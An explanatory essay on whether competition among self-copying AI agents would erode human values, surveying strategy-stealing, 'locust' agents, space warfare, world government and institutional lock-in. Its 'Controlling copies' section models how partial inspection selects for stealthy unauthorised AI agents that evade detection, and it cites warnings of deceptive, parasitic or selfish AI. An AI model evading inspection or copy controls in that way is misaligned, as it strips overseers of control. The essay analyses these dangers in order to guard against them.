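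He also argues that the Malthusian long run was too long to matter much. Before industry, populations grew so slowly that new crops, tools or trade routes often arrived before growth had used up the gains from the last improvement. Plagues and invasions also interrupted growth. Malthusian pressures did exist, and wages in Europe tended to fall before the Black Death and rise after it. But the world's population kept growing instead of settling at a ceiling.

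This criticism applies much less to agents that copy themselves. Suppose a new technology makes it possible to support a population ten times as large. A population that grows by 0.1 per cent a year takes 2,300 years to use up the improvement, while one that doubles every year takes a little over three. New technology would have to arrive constantly to keep the faster-growing population rich. Human history therefore supports Bostrom's view that slow reproduction has protected people's incomes, and it is poor evidence that incomes would stay high if reproduction were fast.

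Another of Devereaux's points does apply here. Two societies can have the same amount of grain per person while one also has tiled roofs, good pottery and clean water from an aqueduct. Under Malthus's theory, they are equally poor, but life in them is very different. Whether ordinary people got such comforts depended partly on how the elite chose to spend the surplus, and they spent much of it on war and monuments.

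Cultural change might also outpace selection for large families, as it seems to have done recently. Unenumerated's *Staving Off Cosmic Malthus* (2009) raises this possibility and two objections to it. The first is that ideas also compete for followers, so those that encourage large families may spread. The second is that computerised minds might evolve as fast as culture does.

### The dream time

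In his 2009 essay "This Is the Dream Time", which he quotes in *Dreamtime Drift*, Hanson calls the present a "dream time" and contrasts it with the eras of our distant ancestors and descendants, whose incomes are much closer to subsistence. Wealth protects people today from their mistakes, so they can hold wildly false beliefs, or values that don't increase their number of descendants, and still live long and happy lives. He expected average consumption to fall well below today's level within a few centuries, or ten thousand years at most.

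Hanson's term covers both delusions that wealth lets people keep and pleasures, such as music, that it lets them afford. Looking back in 2024, he thought he had paid too much attention to the delusions. He had not considered how far behaviour might drift during the dream time, or how painful it might be when strong selection returned.

The writer Scott Alexander agrees that this is the dream time. In *Studies On Slack* (2020), he argues that a break from competition, which he calls "slack", can produce things that constant competition cannot. He gives the example of a planet of eyeless animals. An eye has three parts, which have to evolve in order and are useless until all three are present. Each part raises an animal's need for food by 1 per cent. An animal with a complete eye would beat all the others, but under intense competition, animals with only the first part die out before the second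 can evolve.

Abundance can help these animals even though it does not stop selection. Suppose the first part lowers growth by one percentage point per generation. If the ordinary animals only maintain their numbers, a group with the first part shrinks to 37 per cent of its original size in 100 generations. If the ordinary animals grow by 10 per cent a generation, the group grows by 9 per cent and becomes 5,500 times larger. The group's share of the population falls by about the same proportion in both cases, but with plenty of food it contains many more animals in which the next part might appear.

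Alexander finds similar cases in human history. In his account, Japan's high tariffs after the Second World War protected Toyota from American competitors while it developed a better way to make cars. Bell Labs, which belonged to a telephone monopoly, invented the transistor and the laser. But he doesn't think less competition is always better, because without any, a good design has no advantage over a bad one. American carmakers adopted Toyota's methods only because they were losing customers.

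One reader objected that freedom from pressure doesn't help anyone decide what to try. Useless designs vastly outnumber useful ones, and animals changing at random would never end up with an eye. The reader thought Bell Labs succeeded largely because it chose research that suited its business. Agents that can plan would therefore get more out of slack than blind evolution does, since they could choose which unfinished projects to protect.

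Lineages of agents might not need general abundance to finance long projects. Alexander points out that investors can support an inventor for ten years in return for a share of the eventual profits. A lineage in a Malthusian economy could also save or borrow to finance a promising project, and competition would favour lineages that did this well. It would be much harder to finance experiments that never pay for themselves, such as a new kind of music or a community that works only three days a week. People can try these things now because they have spare income, and they could also use that income to negotiate limits on copying before it disappears.

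## Whether competition selects values or only strategies

An agent that loves music can put it off while the competition lasts, work as hard as its most driven rival for a million years, and then use the resources it has won for music. If every agent can postpone what it values in this way, competition favours hard work but not indifference to music, and music lovers may hold as large a share of the world at the end as they did at the start.

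### The strategy-stealing assumption

The AI researcher Paul Christiano made this idea precise in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that for any strategy an AI with alien values could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that wins about as much influence. The influence has to be flexible, like money or computers, so its owners can decide later how to use it.

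The name "strategy-stealing" comes from a proof about games in which an extra move never hurts. The second player cannot have a guaranteed way to win such a game, because the first player could make any opening move and then use the same method.

In the standard example, a utilitarian AI, which wants as much happiness as possible, competes with a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that wants only paperclips. Both need energy, factories, ships and allies, so both do the same things to get them. If one finds a faster way to build solar panels, the other copies it. They behave differently only when they start to use what they have won for their own goals. Suppose 100 equally strong groups compete and one of them wants paperclips. If all the groups use the same methods, that group can expect to keep about 1 per cent of the resources.

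Christiano offered the assumption as a premise for other arguments, not as an established fact. In the comments, Wei Dai suggested treating it as a goal, since people might have to work hard to make it true.

Even if the strategy-stealing assumption holds, some values do better than others. Christiano accepts that people who care less about the distant future will have less influence over it, but regards this as a one-time loss. Wei Dai replied that a one-time loss could still be enormous. If people spent nine-tenths of their wealth on themselves before investing for the long run, an equally rich rival that had spent nothing would then have ten times as much and could keep that lead.

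Strategy stealing therefore protects values that can be satisfied later. An agent that wants as much music as possible over all of time can compete first and play later, but that wouldn't satisfy an agent that wants to play this evening. Bostrom's eudaemonic agents would lose ground if they insisted on living well throughout the competition, though not necessarily to agents with worse values, since the agents that gained on them might also love music and be more patient.

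### Labour and the values behind it

In his talk "Can Goodness Compete?", Carlsmith distinguishes labour, the values that direct it, and the things those values are about. If parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard does the labour, the parents' love directs it, and the children are what the parents value. Carlsmith expects AIs to outcompete human workers at almost every job. Human values could still compete if people had AIs that earned money and fought on their behalf, then gave those people the proceeds.

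This requires AIs that reliably pursue what their owners want. Building them may take extra time and money, a disadvantage researchers call an alignment tax. Carlsmith sets this problem aside and asks whether good values would still be at a disadvantage if anyone could give an AI any goal without extra time or money.

Wei Dai doubts that the two problems are so separate. People make mistakes and cannot follow very subtle plans, so an AI that defers to them may be unable to copy a rival's best strategies. Christiano answers that the owner can give a broad instruction, such as to make money and keep the owner in control of it, and leave the details to the AI, though the owner then has to trust plans that no human understands.

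### The cost of carrying values along

In 2012, Shulman argued that agents who want to fill the universe with happy lives could spread almost as fast as agents who only want to spread. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations, one of each kind, that begin to colonise an empty universe at the same time. If the civilisation that wants happy lives stopped to enjoy itself at every star, it would fall behind, as colonists who spend resources on leisure do in Hanson's colonisation race. Shulman proposed that it instead spread at nearly full speed until it reaches the most distant galaxies it can, and only then create happy lives.

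Its probes would have to carry instructions for what to do at the end. But a self-copying probe already needs an AI, star maps and a large library of technology. Shulman suggests that the extra instructions might increase the stored data by a billionth and slow the probe by a trillionth. After ten billion light-years, the eudaemonic probes would be a hundredth of a light-year behind.

Even so small a handicap would be decisive in an endless race. But the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach, so the race covers only some billions of light-years. Suppose two civilisations start a distance d apart, spread in all directions at constant speeds, and keep whatever they reach first. If one is k times as fast as the other, the slower one ends up with a sphere of this width:

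`2kd / (k² − 1)`

The table assumes that they start ten light-years apart and ignores the expansion of space during the race.

| Speed advantage of the faster civilisation | Width of the slower one's territory |
|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 1,000 light-years |
| One part in a million | 10 million light-years |
| One part in a billion | 10 billion light-years |
| One part in a trillion | 10 trillion light-years |

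If the speeds differ by one part in a trillion, the sphere would extend far beyond the reachable universe, so each civilisation would get about half of everything. If they differ by 1 per cent, the slower one would get a small corner of its own galaxy. Shulman's conclusion therefore holds if good values take up only storage space, but not if they noticeably slow the probes.

One reader of Shulman's post agreed that the plan could work but thought it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Another doubted that anyone would pay for probes whose benefits lay so far in the future. Shulman replied that probes built only to copy themselves would be even harder to fund.

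### Waste that everyone regrets and waste that someone wants

Competition can destroy much value without favouring bad agents over good ones. Suppose a utilitarian AI and a paperclip maximiser race for 100 galaxies, burn 60 per cent of each galaxy's resources to travel faster, and claim half the galaxies each. Each gets the equivalent of 20 galaxies. If they had agreed to travel slowly and divide the galaxies equally, each would have had 50. Carlsmith calls such races negative-sum, because they leave every party worse off than some available alternative. Arms races are often negative-sum too.

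Since both sides want a deal, they only have to find one that each can trust the other to keep. Carlsmith is optimistic that advanced agents could avoid many negative-sum races through such deals. Beren warns that single-minded AIs, such as one that wants only paperclips and one that wants only staplers, would have less to trade than people do, though even those two would gain from burning fewer resources in a race.

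Carlsmith calls agents "locust-like" if they value growth and resource consumption for their own sake. He imagines one that arrives in a new galaxy and burns it as fast as possible to travel 1 per cent faster to the next. A utilitarian that refuses to do the same falls behind. If it copies the strategy, it keeps up but has little left to make anyone happy with. It cannot persuade the locust to stop by offering it a share of the resources saved, because the locust would burn those too. This is a true failure of strategy stealing, since good values are at a disadvantage even if everyone can make and keep agreements.

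Carlsmith supposes that locusts would welcome an arms race because they love building weapons. That follows if they enjoy consumption of any kind, but locusts that cared mainly about growth might accept a truce if war would make both sides smaller. A truce could protect the utilitarian's galaxies, but not anything on the locusts' side of the border.

Locusts can win by waste only if burning resources makes them meaningfully faster. Shulman expects the eudaemonic civilisation to burn some resources too in the early stages, when a single colony can lead to many others, and to stop as unclaimed space runs out. In evenly filled space, the first half of the distance contains only an eighth of the volume. A civilisation that burned everything in that half and nothing afterwards would still have seven-eighths of its territory to use, and locusts could pull ahead only over the remaining distance.

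The argument also depends on whether competition would actually produce locusts. Carlsmith conceded to a questioner that his example is a little unfair, because he could choose it from all possible values. It would be surprising if no conceivable agent had an advantage over good ones. But he thinks there may be steady pressure toward locusts, because agents that come to want power for its own sake gain a slight edge over agents that want it for something else. Agents could therefore become partly locust-like long before any became complete locusts.

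Beren is more doubtful that one type would take over. In nature, when a species becomes very common, others gain by specialising in exploiting or resisting it, which reduces its advantage. This is a good reason to expect variety in a crowded economy, but it applies less to a race into empty space, where colonists may never meet their rivals.

### Other ways good values could fall behind

Carlsmith lists several more possible failures of strategy stealing. An agent that refuses to lie, steal or break treaties has fewer strategies available. This puts it at a disadvantage only if cheating is still worthwhile after the loss of trust, and only against rivals without similar scruples. Cheating might be more worthwhile than usual in a final scramble for unclaimed galaxies, because others would have fewer later chances to punish it.

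The most competitive strategy might involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny. Good agents could copy it, but they would then be causing the harm. A utilitarian agent might accept a terrible century in return for a billion good years if it could be sure of giving up the harmful methods afterward. An agent that rules out such methods altogether would have to hope that decent ones work nearly as well. The success of liberal societies is encouraging, but Carlsmith points out that this evidence covers only about a hundred years and a small part of the range of possible political systems.

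Good agents may also have to protect vulnerable dependants, such as biological humans. Feeding them and keeping them warm would take only a small share of the resources of a civilisation that used the whole solar system, because Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. Extortion is a more serious danger, because a rival that could destroy Earth might demand far more resources than it takes to run the planet. A paperclip maximiser would have no equivalent dependants for a rival to threaten.

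Some agents may not mind if their descendants' values change, so they would not need to use resources to prevent it. Exact copying takes few resources, but monitoring agents that learn and reflect for thousands of years could take many. Suppose monitoring lowers a lineage's growth rate by 1 per cent, from 3 per cent a year to 2.97. If an unmonitored rival started with equal resources and multiplied them by 10^35, the monitored lineage would have about 45 per cent as much as the rival. If monitoring lowered its growth rate by 10 per cent, it would have about a three-thousandth as much. In a finite universe, a lineage could therefore tolerate a small slowdown but not a large one. If unmonitored lineages won, they would not share any particular set of values, because their values would keep drifting.

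Values can also spread by persuasion, and some may spread more easily than others. That would hurt good values only if worse ones were more persuasive and the agents with power could still change their minds, as people clearly can. Christiano worries that many people will give their resources to an AI with alien values because it seems like a good idea at the time, even if others know how to build a better AI.

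Finally, agents that act without much reflection may get ahead of more careful ones, even when they are mistaken by their own standards. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk gives the example of a rush to launch space probes. How much a delay matters depends on how close the rivals are. If two civilisations 2.5 million light-years apart (about the distance to the Andromeda galaxy) both travel at nearly the speed of light, one that thinks for an extra thousand years before launching still gets 49.98 per cent of the space around them. If they are ten light-years apart, the hasty one arrives before the careful one has launched anything.

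Several of these handicaps could also affect bad agents. Carlsmith accepted in the same discussion that an agent with terrible goals might have its own taboos or weak dependants to protect.

### Whether defence beats attack in space

The main reply to the fear of locusts is that waste would gain them little if defence beats attack in space. In that case, whoever reached a galaxy first could hold it with a small fraction of the galaxy's resources, so good agents would not need to burn their own galaxies to match the locusts' weapons.

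In a talk for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin sets out the physical case, following a 2025 essay by Beren. He imagines war between two civilisations that each use all the energy of a galaxy, 2.5 million light-years apart, and assumes technology at the limits of known physics. They have three main weapons:

- Lasers powered by a whole galaxy might deliver 10^35 watts, enough to blow Earth apart in a few thousandths of a second. They give no warning. But the attacker sees its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. It can hit stars and planets, whose movements are predictable, but not habitats that keep changing course.
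- Heavy projectiles can carry sensors and steer towards a moving target. At 90 per cent of the speed of light, they take more than 250,000 years longer than light to arrive, so a defender that sees the launch has time to respond. It only has to push them slightly off course with its own lasers.
- Invasion ships have to slow down when they arrive.

Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) reprints Beren's argument that slowing down is a serious problem for attackers, because their ships have to carry braking fuel that must be accelerated along with everything else. If a ship needs nine tonnes of fuel to stop each tonne of its own weight, the attacker has to launch ten tonnes to land one. The exhaust also points towards the defender and may be visible for thousands of years. Braking with a magnetic sail would save fuel, but the friction would give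 off radiation that also revealed the ships.

The defender's advantage depends on preparation. A young civilisation concentrated on a few planets could easily lose everything. Wiblin recommends taking hydrogen out of the stars and spreading it among billions of moving habitats, though these would use energy somewhat less efficiently than structures built around stars. He makes an exception for attackers that want destruction for its own sake, since a war that gained them nothing would not deter them. Locusts might come close to this, because they may not regard the resources they burn as a loss, but they would still find it hard to win.

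The commenter on Carlsmith's talk who expected about 20 per cent of the future's value to be lost to locusts, given an 80 per cent chance that defence dominates, also listed several things that could favour attackers. The most efficient structures in space may be too large to dodge attacks, so a safe civilisation would have to do without them. Attackers might also be able to set off supernovae, collapse stars into black holes, or trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in empty space that would spread and destroy everything it reached. The commenter thought there was perhaps a 40 per cent chance that vacuum decay is possible, but counted it separately because it would not win anyone any resources.

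Carlsmith is surprised by how often people confidently tell him that defence would dominate. He says that much depends on the physics, and that he is no expert on it. His caution is reasonable, since nobody has fought a war in space on this scale and the analysis leaves out any technology that depends on unknown physics.

The 20 per cent estimate also seems to assume that locusts take everything if attack dominates and nothing if defence does. But a strong defence would also protect any galaxies the locusts already held. Wiblin himself expects the settlement phase, which might last a few million years, to determine almost entirely who owns what. If locusts reached a third of the galaxies first and used them for nothing worthwhile, the expected loss would rise from 20 to about 47 per cent, even if the chance that defence dominates stayed at 80 per cent.

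The number of galaxies that locusts reached first would depend on how much speed they could gain by wasting resources and on where they started. Probes that already travel at 99.9 per cent of the speed of light can gain at most about 0.1 per cent more speed. If the locusts start 2.5 million light-years away, that advantage would leave the slower civilisation a region about 2.5 billion light-years wide. If they start only ten light-years away, it would leave a region about 10,000 light-years wide, much smaller than the Milky Way. The most dangerous locusts would therefore be those our own civilisation produced before it began to spread.

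## What could halt or redirect selection

Farming spread across most of the world even though early farmers were more malnourished and had more diseases than hunter-gatherers. Few people would have chosen this result, but farming produced more food from the same land, so farmers outnumbered hunter-gatherers and tended to win when the two fought over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming.

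In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi uses this history to introduce the term "evolutionary future", meaning one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Such a future need not be bad. The term doesn't cover compromises between the main powers or competition that somebody set up on purpose, such as elections.

Assadi names three conditions that could each prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong multilateral coordination, and a strong advantage of defence over attack. Any of them could arrive too late. If competition has already changed what the decision-makers value, they will use their freedom to choose a different future from the one people would choose today.

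### World government

A world government could ban a harmful but profitable practice, and no rival state could gain by allowing it. Assadi's main evidence that such a government might form is a long trend towards larger units. Life developed from single cells to complex organisms and then to social groups, and human societies grew from bands of hunter-gatherers to cities, empires and a world economy dominated by one or a few superpowers. But no state has ever ruled the whole world, and the trend could stop at two or three giant powers.

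States might voluntarily hand power to a global institution, though today's global institutions have little power to enforce their decisions. The International Atomic Energy Agency can withhold help with civilian nuclear power from a country that it believes is building a bomb, but it cannot invade. One state might instead conquer the rest after a burst of economic growth. By Assadi's figures, the Industrial Revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 to 15 per cent, and a similar acceleration might take a country from 15 per cent to 95. No country would gain such a share if several accelerated together.

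A world government would still need a policy on selection. Bostrom considers two policies, preventing unwanted variants from arising and changing the conditions that make them fit.

He thinks prevention can only play a supporting role, because he sees no ethical way to remove the people who would already put growth first. Prevention makes more sense against specific dangers, such as powerful AIs with goals hostile to human values.

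The other policy is to arrange laws and institutions so that eudaemonic agents can grow as fast as anyone else in at least part of the economy. Bostrom denies that this would mean helping the weak, because the rules of a society partly determine who is strong in it. For example, a talented thief does well only where the police are bad. The policy would not require eliminating every other kind of agent, since many would be harmless or useful, as other species are to people today.

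### A tax on outsourcing

Bostrom gives the example of taxing uploads that outsource their thinking to specialised modules and using the revenue to subsidise eudaemonic minds. He prefers this to a ban because a ban would also stop the outsourcing that saves the most resources.

Suppose every upload has to do its accounts and make its personal decisions. An upload uses 10 units of computing power for each task it does itself. A specialised module needs 1 unit to do the accounts and 9 to make the decisions. The government taxes each outsourced task at 3 units and gives 3 units to every upload that makes its own decisions.

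| Policy | Outsources both tasks | Outsources only the accounts | Outsources nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 10 | 11 | 20 |
| Tax | 16 | 14 | 20 |
| Tax and subsidy | 16 | 11 | 17 |

The policy makes it cheapest for uploads to outsource their accounts and keep making their own decisions. Without it, uploads that outsource both tasks have the lowest costs and outcompete the rest. The tax covers the subsidy, since each upload that outsources only its accounts pays 3 units and gets 3 back. Society keeps nine-tenths of the savings from outsourcing, whereas a ban would raise everyone's costs to 20.

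The policy works only within the government's territory. If a neighbouring power has no such tax, its uploads can outsource everything for 10 units and outgrow those that need 11. Bostrom therefore argues that only a singleton could control evolution. A local power that favoured eudaemonic activities would lose ground to less scrupulous powers, and selection would resume among the powers themselves.

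Bostrom's conclusion is closer to Assadi's than it seems, because he counts a stable alliance of leading powers as a singleton, so sufficiently binding treaties would qualify. They differ mainly over defence, because an unconquerable power might keep its tax indefinitely, even if its neighbours grew richer.

### Why a free market might not be enough

Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that a free market would protect eudaemonic agents, even though people who value music can pay for it themselves and so have no obvious need for a subsidy. Two of the reasons are that property rights may fail and that eudaemonic agents or their descendants may start to pursue growth.

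The remaining reason is that the survival of eudaemonic agents may be a public good, which benefits everyone who cares about it, including those who give nothing. Suppose a million people want such agents to exist in the distant future, and each unit given to a conservation fund is worth a thousandth of a unit to each of them. A gift of one unit then does 1,000 units' worth of good, but the giver gets back only a thousandth of a unit. Everyone may therefore decide not to give, although all would be far better off if everyone did. Some people would give anyway, as they do to charities now, but the total would probably be much less than they would all like. A tax avoids this by making everyone contribute.

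### Strong multilateral coordination

Independent parties can sometimes restrain competition without a government. Assadi's examples include the fishers of Alanya in Turkey, who in the 1970s limited the number of licences and divided the sea into numbered spots. Each fisher drew a spot by lot and moved to the next one every day, so everyone got a turn at the good ones. The fishers monitored and enforced these rules themselves. On a larger scale, states limited the use of CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

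Copying AI agents would be harder to police than fishing at Alanya, because a fisher can see a boat in the wrong place, while a secret data centre might be far away and look like any other. States would also have more to gain than fishers from breaking an agreement if extra agents could win them a war.

Assadi uses war to explain why bargaining fails even between rational parties. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, one has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war over it, and fighting would cost each side 10. The stronger state can expect 50 from a war and the weaker one 30. Both would therefore prefer any deal that gave the stronger state between 50 and 70.

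States may fail to agree if they have different information about their chances of winning. A state often cannot prove how strong it is without revealing secrets that would help its enemy. Better cryptography might let it prove only what the other side needs to know.

The stronger state may also be unable to commit to the deal. Suppose it receives 60, and the extra territory raises its chance of winning a later war to 80 per cent. It could then expect 70 from fighting for the whole territory, so it would have a reason to break the agreement. To prevent this, each state could deposit money that it loses if it cheats. A deposit of more than 10 would be enough here, but a deposit would do little to restrain a power that expected to win everything, including control of the deposit.

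Rivals might also build robots together to enforce their treaties, but each side would have to trust the shared design. A 2015 programming contest shows why this is difficult. It asked for nuclear inspection software that would look honest to expert judges but accept fake warheads. The winning program could mistake an object containing very little nuclear material for a real weapon, so a country using it could have received credit for dismantling warheads it still had.

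Some writers expect advanced AIs to coordinate almost perfectly by showing one another their code. Assadi doubts this because, if these AIs resemble today's neural networks, their code may be as hard for them to interpret as our brains are for us. He also considers whether powers will fight less as they get richer, since most people value each extra dollar less than the last. But he warns that this is a fact about present human psychology, which selection might well change by favouring agents that always want more.

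### Permanent alliances

Even if coordination failed and war broke out, less efficient eudaemonic agents might survive by bargaining with rival coalitions, as Bostrom notes. Suppose two coalitions each have 45 per cent of military strength and unattached eudaemonic agents have the other 10 per cent. Whichever coalition recruits them will have the advantage, so both may offer generous terms. The eudaemonic agents would have much less bargaining power if one coalition already had 60 per cent.

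Ordinarily, the winners could abandon their weaker allies after the war. Bostrom suggests that advanced minds might make an alliance permanent by letting others scan them and control their motives. Eudaemonic agents on the losing side might still die out, and the argument holds only if nobody uses a weapon that kills everyone. The victorious alliance would in effect be a singleton, but Bostrom considers war a wasteful way to create one and would rather do so without it.

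### Strong defensive advantage

If defence is much easier than attack, a society can ignore its competitors and still decide its own future. Assadi's example is the Andamanese, who live on islands in the Indian Ocean. Farmers displaced hunter-gatherers on the large continents, but for a long time they had no ships that could reach the most remote islands. Some Andamanese still live as hunter-gatherers.

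The sea protected isolated island peoples only until ships improved. Today, the most isolated group depends partly on an Indian law that forbids outsiders to visit. A defensive advantage therefore has to survive new technology, or last until another form of protection can replace it.

Space might eventually give societies more lasting protection from outsiders. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will carry groups of galaxies too far apart for anything to travel between them. Before then, that protection depends largely on whether defenders would have the advantage over attackers in space, which is uncertain. Even permanent safety from outsiders would not stop selection among the agents inside each territory, so every society would still need its own way of controlling that selection.

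### The chance that all three conditions fail

Assadi gives no estimate of his own, but he provides a formula for readers who think an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of the three conditions:

`P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defence)`

Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier conditions have failed. If all three are 50 per cent, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least 12.5 per cent. It could be higher, because a world government might have the power to stop competition but not use it.

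The minimum would fall to 1 per cent if each condition had a chance of nearly 80 per cent. None of those chances is close to certainty, but the conditions are likely to fail together. States that distrust one another too much to form a government will probably also struggle to agree on strong treaties. If the chance of no world government is still 50 per cent, the chance of no strong coordination given that is 80 per cent, and the chance of no strong defence given both is 50 per cent, the minimum is 20 per cent.

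The formula depends on the assumption that competition without these conditions would lead to an outcome almost nobody wanted. If agents with many different values could all compete equally well now and pursue those values later, the outcome might be close to what they would have chosen. Assadi gives good reasons not to dismiss an evolutionary future, but not good reasons to think it likely.

### Controlling copies

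Müller and colleagues want governments to act before AI systems begin to evolve on their own. They recommend above all that AI reproduction stay under "absolute and complete" centralised human control, according to Hungary's HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research.

They demand so much because partial control can select for agents that evade it. Suppose a million unauthorised agents are running, and each becomes five every month. Inspectors then find and delete 90 per cent of them, so their number halves each month. But one agent belongs to a stealthier type. Inspectors find only 60 per cent of that type, so its number doubles each month.

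| Month | Ordinary agents | Stealthy agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,001 |
| 10 | 977 | 1,024 | 2,001 |
| 20 | 1 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,577 |

A campaign against unauthorised agents appears to succeed for ten months. After twenty months, there are more of these agents than at the start, and nearly all of them are hard to find.

Imperfect control can still prevent this. If each agent becomes five every month, inspectors will eventually eliminate any type if they delete more than 80 per cent of its agents each month. But they have to reach this level for every type, including those that nobody has discovered yet. Slower copying would let inspectors miss more agents and still succeed. If each agent only doubled every month, deleting 60 per cent of the stealthy type each month would be enough to eliminate it.

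Rana and Singh think regulators need more specific rules. They propose that developers of powerful agents keep lineage records of changes to an agent's prompts, memory, tools and training. Agents would not be able to acquire cloud computers or release themselves without supervision. Each version would carry a digital signature that the authorities could revoke. The signatures would be useful only if computer owners refused to run agents without a valid one, and one careless provider could host a large population of such agents.

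Müller and colleagues also warn of a trade-off between how useful an AI is and how easily people can control it. In a multipolar future, each power would be tempted to relax its controls to gain an advantage. Central control over copying would therefore need either a world government or an agreement strong enough to bind the powers.

### Whether an arrangement could last

A world government that lasted a million years and then broke up would have prevented competition for only a small part of the future. In "Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In" (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that advanced AI could make much longer arrangements possible. AI systems could preserve detailed goals, and institutions built from these systems could pursue those goals for millions or even trillions of years.

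Values change in human societies partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. AI systems need not age, and error correction can keep their stored goals intact. If a system drifts, its operators can restore an earlier version. Unlike a written constitution, such a system could also explain what its founders meant and respond to situations they had not foreseen.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that loyal automated armies and bureaucracies could also let rulers rely on a much smaller coalition of supporters. Without competition from other states, a global government's constitution could last for an extremely long time.

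Preserving AI agents' goals is easier than controlling all the behavior those goals allow. A government made up of AI agents would have internal competition. If departments that approved more applications received larger budgets, lenient inspectors might multiply, even if each had passed a check of its goals. Someone would have to watch for selection both among companies and their agents and among the agents that oversee them.

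Even a small, constant risk of collapse would eventually end any arrangement that halts or redirects selection. An arrangement with a 0.1 per cent chance of collapsing each century has a 90 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years, but less than a 0.01 per cent chance of lasting a million. To last indefinitely, its risk of collapse has to keep falling. If the risk were 1 per cent in the first century and halved every century after that, the arrangement would have about a 98 per cent chance of never collapsing.

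Bostrom proposes something similar for a singleton that spreads through space. Every colony would have a fundamental desire to obey the basic law, and the law would require stricter checks on new colonies as technology improved. The singleton could also put off most colonisation until it knew how to keep its colonies loyal. No one knows whether the risk could keep falling for millions of years, because no human institution has lasted nearly that long.

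### Tyranny, stagnation and permanent mistakes

The more durable a world government is, the more harm it can do. Bostrom accepts that a singleton would reduce some risks but increase others, including the risk that an oppressive regime becomes global and permanent. People have escaped past tyrannies by moving abroad, and foreign armies have overthrown some of those regimes. Under a world government, there would be no other country to flee to and no foreign army to help.

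Assadi quotes Caplan's argument that a global totalitarian state would be unusually stable. Its rulers would see no better society elsewhere, and could let science and the economy stagnate without falling behind anyone. Stagnation might even help them, because it is easier to avoid all change than to work out which changes threaten the regime. Hanson adds that if a world government had no competitors to keep it efficient, it might decay, as old firms and legal systems often do.

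A well-meaning government could also make its mistakes permanent. The tax on outsourcing, for example, would require officials to decide which activities are worth subsidising, and they might be wrong. A world constitution written in 1700 and enforced by incorruptible machines might have protected slavery to this day. Founders could reduce this danger by allowing amendments, but that would also leave the arrangement open to drift and manipulation.

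Assadi also doubts that people can do much to prevent an evolutionary future. If competition has shaped history more than deliberate choice has, attempts to choose the future may have little effect. He suggests that multilateral coordination may be a more promising goal than world government.

### The case for several powers

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer several superintelligent AIs to one because they think people would be less likely to be disempowered. Some of the AIs may share human values. People could also form coalitions with those that do not, as small states gain influence by allying with larger ones, but they would need something to offer, such as votes, property or military bases.

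Beren Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, argues that having several powers would let people learn from experience. A single dominant AI would need the right values from the start, while a flawed AI with rivals might do limited damage that developers could study and correct. But having several powers also risks evolutionary competition and failed coordination.

The main danger that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge is persistent conflict between AIs, in which people could become civilian casualties. They accept that if such conflict were likely enough, taking a one-time risk on a single AI might be safer.

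Whether people are safer under a single AI or among several powers depends on how far ahead one looks. Suppose a single AI has a 10 per cent chance of sharing human values and keeping people safe for ever, and would otherwise destroy them. Suppose several powers have a 1 per cent chance per century of starting a war that kills everyone. People would be more likely to survive among several powers for about the first 23,000 years, and less likely after that. But they could use those years to make war less likely, or to learn how to build an AI that could safely be put in charge.

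## What a fair reading of these arguments requires

How much people should risk to prevent harmful evolution depends partly on how likely it is, and the main writers on the subject make claims of very different strengths. Bostrom writes early in his 2004 paper that it "will not claim that this is what will happen". Müller, Steels and Szathmáry write in the abstract of their 2026 PNAS paper that AI capable of Darwinian evolution "may soon emerge", and Robin Hanson has given dates and odds.

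### Possibilities, defaults and forecasts

Here, a possibility is an outcome that nobody has ruled out, a default is what would happen if nobody intervened, and a forecast is a claim about what will happen, taking any interventions into account.

| Author | Claim | Condition | Time horizon | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Evolution could remove everything we value | Competition rewards giving up what we value, and no singleton prevents it | None given, but short if minds can copy themselves | Possibility |
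| Hanson, on space | Life at the frontier of colonisation will be hard | Nobody owns unclaimed stars or controls the colonists | A million years | Forecast, with at least a 5 per cent chance of fitting at least 5 per cent of our descendants |
| Hanson, on income | Average consumption will fall far below today's level | Wealth stops growing faster than population | A few centuries, or ten thousand years at most | Forecast |
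| Hendrycks | The most influential AI agents will be selfish | Companies and armies compete without worldwide coordination | The coming decades | Default that he considers likely |
| Assadi | Competition could take the world in a direction almost nobody would choose | No world government, strong coordination or strong defence | The long run | Possibility |
| Carlsmith | Good values could lose even if AIs do what their owners want | Some rival values have an advantage, and nobody restrains them | Well beyond the next century | Possibility that he considers plausible |
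| Müller and colleagues | AI could begin to evolve and become deceptive and parasitic | People lose control of copying | Soon | Possibility that it begins, firm prediction of what would follow |

Bostrom's main conclusion is that if evolution would by default remove what we value, only a singleton could prevent it. He sees no strong reason to believe or disbelieve that evolution would do this, and he adds that which policies make sense today is a separate question. Citing him as showing that the world needs a single government now would therefore be a mistake.

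Hendrycks's title, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, is unqualified. In the text, he argues that natural selection "may be a dominant force" in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. He concludes that the most influential agents will probably be selfish. This conclusion follows only if both premises are quite probable. If the first has a 60 per cent chance of being true, and the second has a 70 per cent chance given the first, the chance that both are true is 42 per cent. He also introduces his main scenario as "realistic" and soon afterwards calls it "far from certain".

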